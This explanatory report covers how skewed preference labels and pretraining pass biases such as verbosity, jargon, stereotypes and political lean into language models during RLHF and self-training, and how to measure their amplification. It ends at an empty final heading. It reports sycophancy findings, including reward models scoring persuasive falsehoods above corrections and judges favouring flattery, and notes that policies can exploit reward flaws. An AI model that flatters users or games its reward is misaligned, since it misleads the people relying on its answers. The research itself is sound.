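# How biased preference data shapes the behaviour of language models

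## How preference-based training and self-improvement work

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of writing. The resulting model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. Preference-based training is the later stage that turns this text predictor into something people can talk to. People or other models compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like the marked ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

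These judgements reflect more than quality. If labellers tend to pick the longer answer, the one that agrees with the user, or the one closer to their own politics, the data have a skew, a systematic tilt that training can pass on to the model. The mechanics of training affect how large the skew is in the model's behaviour and how it changes when developers repeat the training on text the model has written.

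### From two answers to a reward

Suppose a user asks a language model how long to boil an egg. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers call it the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. Suppose they sample two answers from the policy. Answer A explains egg-boiling over three paragraphs, and answer B gives the time in one line. A labeller picks A. The prompt and its two answers, with A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected", form a preference pair.

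*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI pipeline that later work used as a template. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a different labeller would have judged more than a quarter of the pairs differently.

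Models now supply many of the labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Some developers label answers without comparing them. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took every chosen answer from a large Qwen model and every rejected answer from a very small one, so the label depended only on which model wrote the answer.

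The next step condenses the pairs into a reward model. This is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a judge picks A over B to

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

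Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. For one pair, this loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is one point higher and 1.31 when it is one point lower. If many people judged the egg answers and 73% of them picked the long one, the average loss would be smallest with A's reward one point higher, because σ(1) is 0.73. Training therefore moves the reward difference towards the log-odds of the labellers' choice. Most pairs get only one label or a few, so the reward model has to estimate such shares by pooling similar pairs. It does this fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers at a time, and these models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

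### The objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, the developers optimise the policy. Chasing reward alone would be risky, since the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that without a constraint the policy can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which training starts. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

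(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number β is the weight on staying close to π_ref, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on:

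π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of KL into the objective and collecting terms gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximises the objective.

In the egg question, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives the long answer A 20% of the time, and A's reward is one point higher than B's. The solution multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/β), so the share of long answers rises from 20% to 40% with β = 1, to 65% with β = 0.5, and to 99.98% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.5 and rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, a policy that stays at the reference scores 0.20 on the objective. A policy that always gives the long answer also scores 0.20, because a penalty of 0.80 is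 subtracted from its reward of 1. The penalty makes the 65% mixture better than either, with a score of 0.41. Because the solution multiplies the reference model's odds, an answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward.

Papers disagree on what β means. In this report, β is always the coefficient of the KL penalty, and results from papers with the opposite convention are converted to match. For example, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimisation and the solution contains exp(βr). Its β = 10 is β = 0.1 here.

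### How the training methods relate to the solution

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward. Developers train the model to raise the probability of each example answer, and the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of the examples. If 30% of the examples are long, an ideally trained model gives long answers 30% of the time. In Lambert's account, SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data to the policy, which favours covering everything in the data, whereas reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence from the policy to π_opt, which allows the policy to concentrate on a few high-reward kinds of answer. SFT usually comes first and produces π_ref. SFT moves the model towards high reward only if someone has already selected the examples by reward.

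Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the β log Z term cancels. The only models in the resulting loss are the policy and the reference model, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is the π_opt for the best-fitting reward. Real training runs deviate from this result. According to Lambert, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one more steeply, and some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to answers that appear in no pair.

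PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are reinforcement learning algorithms. In each round, the current policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes better-than-expected answers more likely and the others less likely. PPO trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Shapira and colleagues treat PPO as an approximation to π_opt that is good when the model is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without the additional model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and so do rewards of 0.1, 0, 0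 and 0. This removes the size of the reward difference, so GRPO behaves roughly as if every prompt had its own β. The closed-form solution is therefore a less accurate guide to GRPO than to PPO. It is less accurate still for reasoning models, because many developers switch off the KL penalty when training them, as Lambert notes. With β at zero, the formula puts all probability on the top-scoring answers, and how close the policy gets to that point depends on when training stops.

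Best-of-N draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model itself. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the reference model's answers towards high reward, and that N sets how strongly. When no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If long answers make up 20% of the draws and always outscore short ones, best-of-4 returns a long answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a lead of a tenth of a point would give the same figures as a lead of ten points, whereas in π_opt the size of the lead matters a great deal.

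### Training in rounds

Developers usually train a model in more than one round, where a round is one cycle of generating data, labelling or selecting it, and training on it. Lambert writes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude had gone through many rounds by 2026, though some newer recipes train several specialised models in parallel and then merge their skills into one. Multi-round procedures differ mainly in where the judgements come from.

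In iterated training with fresh labels, the newest policy writes the answers, people or an outside model compare them, and the developers fit a new reward model and train a new policy on it. Ouyang and colleagues say this loop can continue indefinitely, although most of their own comparisons came from the SFT models and only some from later policies. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant for mathematics in which the reward model's labels come from checking the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the reward model further on the new policy's outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, and then made the current policy the new reference model. They ran two rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first.

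Self-training needs no new comparisons. The model generates many answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30, a filter keeps the best, and the developers run SFT on those. The filter can be a reward model from an earlier stage or a mechanical check, such as whether the final number in a calculation is right. Most authors call this rejection sampling, though some use that name for best-of-N, which selects answers in the same way but involves no training. Which version of the model generates the answers also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared sampling from the original SFT model throughout training with sampling from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did better later, once the changing model's outputs had drifted away from the original's.

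In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, then scores them under a separate instruction to act as judge. The developers use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected halves of a preference pair, and train the model on these pairs, usually with DPO. The updated model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. Training can therefore change the standard of judgement as well as the answers, whereas a fixed filter applies the same standard in every round.

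All of these procedures leave open which model the next round of training starts from. In continued training it starts from the previous round's model. In restarted training it goes back to the original model each time and takes only the data from the latest one. With M0 for the original model and D1, D2 and D3 for the data of successive rounds:

```
Continued:   M0 --D1--> M1 --D2--> M2 --D3--> M3

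Restarted:   M0 --D1--> M1
             M0 --D2--> M2
             M0 --D3--> M3

In both, M0 generates D1, M1 generates D2, and M2 generates D3.
```

The iterative scheme in *DeepSeekMath* is continued training. The training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 included a restart. Lambert recounts that its developers sampled answers from an earlier reinforcement-learning model, filtered them heavily and used them to train the base model. The difference matters for anything that might build up over time, because a habit from round one can reach round three through both the model's parameters and the data under continued training, but only through the data under restarted training. In continued training, the KL penalty can tie every round to M0, or it can tie each round only to the model before it, so that the reference model changes along with the policy.

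In the egg example, the skew entered only when 73% of labellers chose three paragraphs over one line that answered the question. Every later step was a calculation based on those choices. After one round of training, what share of the model's answers will be long, and what share after many rounds?

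## What counts as bias in preference data

Whether a preference for longer answers is biased depends on what the labels should measure and how much of the preference is for length itself. If 73% of labellers choose three paragraphs about boiling an egg over one line, the extra text may be padding, or it may explain what a beginner needs to know, so the percentage alone does not establish a bias.

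Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define bias in model judges in a way that also works for people. They call a judge biased if its verdict changes systematically with attributes of an answer that don't matter for the task, such as tone or formatting, or with the context in which the judge sees the answer, while the qualities that do matter stay the same. A judge who accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because they can't work it out has made an error but hasn't shown bias.

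The same idea gives a measure of skew for a whole dataset. Take every preference pair in which exactly one answer has some trait t. Then

skew(t) = (share of those pairs in which the answer with t is the chosen one) − m(t).

Here m(t) is the share of comparisons that the answer with the trait would win if the two answers differed in nothing else and the raters applied the intended standard. For a trait that is irrelevant to the task, m(t) is 50%, so if the longer of two equally useful answers wins 60% of the time, the skew towards length is 10 percentage points. Anyone with the dataset can count how often answers with the trait win, but setting m(t) requires a view about what makes an answer good and who gets to decide.

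### Noise, and shifts that look like noise

Raters sometimes misread a response or click the wrong one. Suppose that without these mistakes, responses with a given trait would beat responses without it in a share p of comparisons. If the mistakes flip a random share e of the labels, that share becomes p(1 − 2e) + e. With e at 10%, a share of 73% falls to 68%, while a share of 50% stays at 50%. Random mistakes pull shares towards 50%, so they weaken real preferences but cannot create a preference for a trait that nobody cares about.

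Zhou and colleagues' results show why the direction of changed verdicts matters. They took pairs in which people had marked one answer as better, mostly altered them to give the worse answer an irrelevant advantage, and counted how many verdicts changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, so it clearly favoured the added traits. For one of the Skywork reward models, a widely used open family, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.056). The benchmark's headline figure for that model, 11.4% of correct verdicts overturned, therefore includes many changes that reflect instability rather than a consistent bias.

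What looks like ordinary fatigue could bias raters' labels in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, that answer's overall share rises by f × δ. In their illustration, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53%. A reward model that fitted this exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if the new ones worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than their size suggests. If raters work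 in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

All of those numbers are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but they have not measured the effect in any deployed dataset. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related job. The most direct test is whether a rater's preferences change as exposure accumulates, and it requires records that only companies hold. The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

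Some labels may express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. Such answers would be noise if they were random, but in two preference datasets the researchers found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping raters also changes whose views are counted, so it is hard to say which majority was closer to the truth.

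### When a lean is a legitimate preference

Suppose raters choose the less formal of two answers 60% of the time because they like it better. A developer who favours formal prose may call this a bias, but whether it is one depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative panel whose choice gives the developers a reason to act even if they disagree with it.

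The raters' role determines m(t). If they stand in for designers who are indifferent to formality, m(t) is 50%, and an observed 60% is a skew of 10 points. If they are a representative panel with authority over style, m(t) is itself 60%, and the skew is zero. The role also determines whom to recruit, since questions of medical fact require expertise and questions of public taste require a fair sample. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often explain such choices only partially or not at all, so some arguments about biased data can't be settled from the data.

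### Three ways to skew a dataset

In the most familiar kind of bias, the labels themselves favour a trait. For example, raters might pick the longer of two equally useful answers 60% of the time.

A dataset can also be skewed when every rater reports their preferences faithfully, if the raters don't represent the population. Suppose 70% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer the more casual answer. If the two groups are equally large in the population, 55% of people prefer the casual answer. In a pool where 80% of the raters are young, 64% would prefer it, a skew of 9 percentage points. An unbalanced set of prompts can have the same effect. Outsiders usually can't check the mix of raters because, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes, public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics. The PRISM dataset, one of the two that Ghafouri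 and colleagues used, is an exception.

Finally, a trait may simply correlate with quality. If raters always choose the more complete answer, and the longer answer is the more complete one in 80% of pairs, then the longer answer wins 80% of the time. The skew is 30 points, yet no label is wrong. A reward model that could detect length but not completeness would score longer answers 1.39 points higher, exactly as it would if the raters strongly preferred length for its own sake.

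### Length, jargon and other hard cases

The standard hard case is an answer that is longer because it is more complete. Choosing it shows no bias, because readers want the extra steps and those steps take more words. To test whether length itself influences the choice, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content. Such pairs are rare in natural data, so researchers have to write them.

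In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human judgements with reward-model scores for five traits: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each of 100 questions per trait, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, scored the same pairs.

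People chose the lengthened answer 33.7% of the time and the jargon-laden one 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose them 60.1% and 47.5% of the time. The reward models also chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They picked the list 89.5% of the time, but people picked it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about one pair in eight. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. Three general-purpose models that the researchers used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

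The researchers then looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork training examples. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where nothing else changes, people still like lists, so much of the lean towards structure may be a preference they would stand by. They dislike jargon in those pairs, so its small advantage in the training data probably comes from something that often accompanies it, such as expertise, or from a different set of raters. If m for jargon is near 21%, a share of 54.4% is a skew of more than 30 points, although it looks close to even.

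Across the five traits, a trait's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the controlled pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn weak patterns in the data into strong preferences. The overall rates support this conclusion better than the pair-by-pair comparisons do. The reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but those majorities were weak. For length, the three raters' agreement score was 71.9%. A two-to-one vote scores 67% on this measure, and three raters choosing at random would average 75%. Some of the models' apparent disagreement with people must therefore come from the raters disagreeing with each other.

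### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with the user poses the same difficulty as length, because users are often right. The best-known evidence of a skew comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression, a model of the Bradley-Terry kind, to predict the raters' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were modest, with no feature changing the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness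 also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

A second test compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with highly persuasive answers that agreed with the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher in 45% of cases. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so some of their choices may have reflected a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for agreement.

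Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, taking into account whether the user was correct. They used a model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. Its labels for inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

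| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right and agreement was the better answer. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, raters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries to study differences in values, leaned slightly the other way. The skew therefore depends on who rates, on which prompts and under what instructions, so it is too broad to say that human raters reward flattery. The comparison also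 does not control for the answers' other qualities, so even the figure of 23.4 may partly reflect qualities that tend to accompany agreement. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which people gave priority to answers that shared their stance and were less sensitive to errors than advanced models, which put more weight on correctness. This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that model judges are prone to favour flattery, perhaps because the studies used different questions.

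### Stereotypes that cancel out

Averages can hide skews in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on 2,123 pairs of sentences from StereoSet. In each pair, one continuation of a short text fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters chose the stereotype 51% of the time, which looks neutral. But it chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about occupations, and in only 43% about race and 40% about religion.

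Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the opposite in either category. On race, seven leaned toward the stereotype and seven against it. Tests of the same bias also gave different results. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, but it chose the gender stereotype in about two thirds of the StereoSet pairs. Small changes in how the researchers posed the task altered between 9% and 32% of individual decisions in the pronoun test, so a single score is weak evidence of a model's bias.

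Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models ranked higher on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for such models, tended to make fewer stereotypical choices on race and religion, but not on gender. This link disappeared when they compared only models built on the same family of pretrained models. They did not examine the preference labels, but the importance of the model family suggests that the labels are only part of the explanation.

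### What the pretrained model brings

A reward model starts as a language model, so it has associations from that earlier training before it sees any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether these associations remain after training on preferences. They had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 variations of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

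To rule out the data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference pairs and settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With another dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. These experiments used small models, one-word answers and one pair of values, so the number of pairs needed in other settings could be quite different.

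Both reward models learned from the same labels, so the labels cannot explain why the models differ. The comparison does not show how much of either model's bias is inherited rather than learned from the data, because the data may also be biased. It does weaken inferences about labellers drawn directly from a reward model's preferences, including the inference that Skywork's raters taught reward models to favour jargon.

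The policy can inherit a bias in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. A pretrained bias can therefore enter the formula for π_opt twice, through the reference model's probabilities and through the reward. Perfectly balanced labels would not remove the bias in the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives long answers 20% of the time and the reward does not depend on length, the trained policy will also give them 20% of the time.

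## What counts as amplification, and how it is measured across rounds

Suppose a model gives long answers 20% of the time. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, 40% of which are long, and it then gives long answers 30% of the time. The bias has grown relative to the original model, but the share of long answers is still 10 points below the share in the data. "Amplification" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper names its baseline, as are "persistence" (the bias stays about the same) and "decay" (it shrinks).

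### Choosing a baseline

Researchers measure amplification by comparing a trained model's bias with one of four baselines. Comparing it with the proportion of biased examples in the training data shows whether training exaggerated the bias in that data. Comparing it with the original model's bias shows whether training made the model more biased. A comparison with the model from the first round shows whether further rounds added to the effect, and a comparison with a model trained in parallel on human-written text shows whether it mattered that a model wrote the data.

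Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on 1,518 US news articles split evenly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then ran ten rounds in which each model trained on articles written by the one before. In the basic version, the share of right-leaning articles peaked at 67.6% in round 6. In a variant that kept 10% of the human articles in every round's data, the share was 41.9% in round 10. The table gives the difference in percentage points from three baselines.

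| Baseline | Right-leaning share | Basic version, round 6 | Variant, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 33.3% | +34.3 | +8.6 |
| Original GPT-2 | 46.8% | +20.8 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 trained once on the human articles | 53.7% | +13.9 | −11.8 |

The variant amplified the bias relative to the data but reduced it relative to either model. The researchers did not run ten rounds on human articles alone, so the table has no fourth row. That run would have been useful because a single round on balanced human articles had already raised the share from 46.8% to 53.7%.

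Both the preference data and the original model can be hard to use as baselines. Preference pairs give the share of comparisons a trait wins, while the model's behaviour is measured as the share of its answers that have the trait, so the two are not directly comparable. If long answers win 60% of comparisons and the original model gives them 20% of the time, the ideal policy with β = 1 gives them 27% of the time. The bias has grown even though 27% is below 60%. The original model can also be impossible to score. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions to base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever it was.

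### The scores and their formulas

The simplest measure is the bias rate:

bias rate = (answers that show the bias) / (all answers scored).

It is hard to decide which answers show the bias. A keyword rule, which counts particular words, would catch the change in one of the GPT-2 articles from the original's "undocumented immigrants" to "illegal immigrants", but it would miss a change of argument made in the same vocabulary. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can pick up subtler patterns. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained one on articles labelled by the outlet's leaning, and it reached an F1 score of 0.92 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect). A judge model assesses each answer using written instructions and needs no labelled examples, but it has its own biases.

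If a classifier's error rate stays the same from round to round, its errors shrink a trend but cannot create one, just as raters' random mistakes do with a preference. A changing error rate, however, can create a trend.

Liu and colleagues needed a measure for opinions. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. A proportion p of the training examples carried group 1's answer and the rest carried group 2's. With n1 and n2 for the number of test questions on which the model's answer matches each group,

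agreement score = n1 / (n1 + n2)

amplification score = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5.

Suppose p is 0.7 and a model matches group 1 on 78 questions, group 2 on 20 and neither on 2. Its agreement score is 78/98, or 0.80, and its amplification score is +0.10. The amplification score is undefined at p = 0.5, so it cannot measure a model's shift to one side after balanced training.

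The researchers recorded only the model's most probable option as its answer, which can produce a positive amplification score even when the model has learned the data's proportions correctly. A model that had learned a 60:40 mixture perfectly would give group 1's answer a probability of 60% on every question, so that answer would always be recorded. The model's agreement score would be 1.0 and its amplification score +0.4, although answers sampled from it would match the data exactly.

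Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with full probability distributions, and the amplification scores fell but stayed positive. This second version is

agreement = 1/2 + (d2 − d1) / (2 × d12),

where d1 and d2 are the model's average distances from the two groups' survey answers and d12 is the distance between the groups. It does not settle the matter, because real groups are often much less one-sided than the majority answers in the training data. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose an option, a model that gives it 60% has d1 = 0.05, d2 = 0.15 and d12 = 0.10, and again scores 1.0. The average probability of group 1's answer would be a fairer comparison with p.

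Other scores measure how strongly a trait shows. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, first trained a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism into a model, which they call the seeded model, and then trained further models on its outputs. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to 12 prompts per trait from 1 to 100. The researchers averaged the possible ratings by the probability the judge gave each one, so 40% on 75, 30% on 80 and 20% on 70 makes 75.6. They declared amplification if

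(trait score in round j) − (trait score of the seeded model) ≥ 15 for some round j ≥ 4.

The threshold is 15 points, chosen to stay above the noise in the judge's ratings. Under this rule, a large enough spike in round 7 alone counts as amplification, but a lasting rise of 14 points does not. A trait score of 50 could mean that every answer is moderately sycophantic or that half are extremely so, which makes it different from a bias rate of 50%.

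Disparate bias is about how well a model serves different groups:

disparate bias = accuracy for group 1 − accuracy for group 2.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, measured the gap between the shares of easy and hard mathematics problems that a model solved at the first attempt. This gap can narrow because the model gets worse at both. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 40% on easy problems and from 40% to 15% on hard ones, the gap narrows from 40 points to 25, although the model has lost half its accuracy on the easy problems and more than 60% on the hard ones. The gap in their experiments also narrowed as overall accuracy fell, so both accuracies need to be reported with it.

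### A worked example

In a political experiment from the same study, Wang, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on news articles, then trained it for three rounds on its own continuations of articles. A control run used human-written text instead of the model's. After each round, the model continued 1,000 unseen articles, half from left-leaning outlets and half from right-leaning ones. A classifier labelled each continuation left or right. The bias score is the share labelled right, so an unbiased model should score about 0.50. The log-odds of a score b are log(b / (1 − b)).

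| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 | +15.5 | +0.68 |
| Human-written | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 | +3.9 | +0.16 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.116 | +11.6 | +0.52 |

The raw change of 15.5 points indicates that, by this classifier, the finished model's continuations lean further right than those of the model that entered the loop, but it doesn't identify the cause. In both runs, the researchers deliberately cut the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% to imitate a group of users who drift away. (These figures come from the appendix; the main text reverses the starting split.) That cut and three more rounds of training together moved the control by 3.9 points.

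The net change of 11.6 points is the better estimate of what model-written text added, if the two runs differed in nothing else. In log-odds, the net change is 0.52, so model-written text multiplied the odds of a right-leaning continuation by about 1.7 compared with human text. Log-odds make the result easier to compare with theory, because the ideal policy under a KL penalty also multiplies odds. They also allow a comparison with a bias that started at 10% or 90%.

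With 1,000 test articles, the 11.6-point gap has a margin of sampling error of about 4 points either way, so the choice of articles is unlikely to explain it. That margin doesn't include chance variation in training, and the paper gives only one figure per round, with no spread across runs. Liu and colleagues repeated some of their training with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the data and other chance elements. The typical standard deviation of their agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. Their score is a different measure, so this range is only a rough guide. At its upper end, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 11 points, and a gap of 11.6 would be unremarkable. At its lower end, chance variation in training would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

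The average quality of the text, scored from 0 for noise to 3 for clean prose, fell from 2.54 to 2.25 with model-written data and rose slightly, to 2.58, in the control. Some of the net change could therefore come from how the classifier handles worse writing.

### Text that has broken down

A classifier that must choose between political leanings has no category for nonsense, so it can assign a leaning to incoherent text with high confidence. By round 4, one of the GPT-2 articles consisted largely of repeated fragments and attributed Donald Trump's travel ban to Barack Obama, yet the classifier gave it a 99.5% probability of being right-leaning. Judge models can also give high scores to degenerate text. In one run by Roe and colleagues, the answers degenerated into almost nothing but lucky emojis, and the judge rated them close to the maximum for superstitious optimism.

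Milder damage to the text may also affect measurements of bias. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation to 3,822 responses on stereotype-related topics and had four judge models assess them before and after. The noise turned neutral verdicts into biased ones up to 120 times as often as the reverse, though the ratio was closer to even for the more robust judges. They did not test text degraded by repeated training. If the effect carries over to such text, a constant bias will appear to grow as the writing gets worse.

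Perplexity, the usual check on quality, can fail at the same time. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and low values normally indicate fluent writing. But repetitive text is also easy to predict, so it can score low too. In one series of GPT-2 samples, perplexity fell from 6.7 to 3.2 between the first trained model and round 4, while the quality score dropped from 2.6 to 2.0. Roe and colleagues compute perplexity on short blocks with no earlier context, so that a phrase is not easy to predict just because it appeared shortly before. They also have a judge rate coherence from 1 to 100. It would help to compute the bias rate a second time on only the coherent answers.

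### Ceilings and floors

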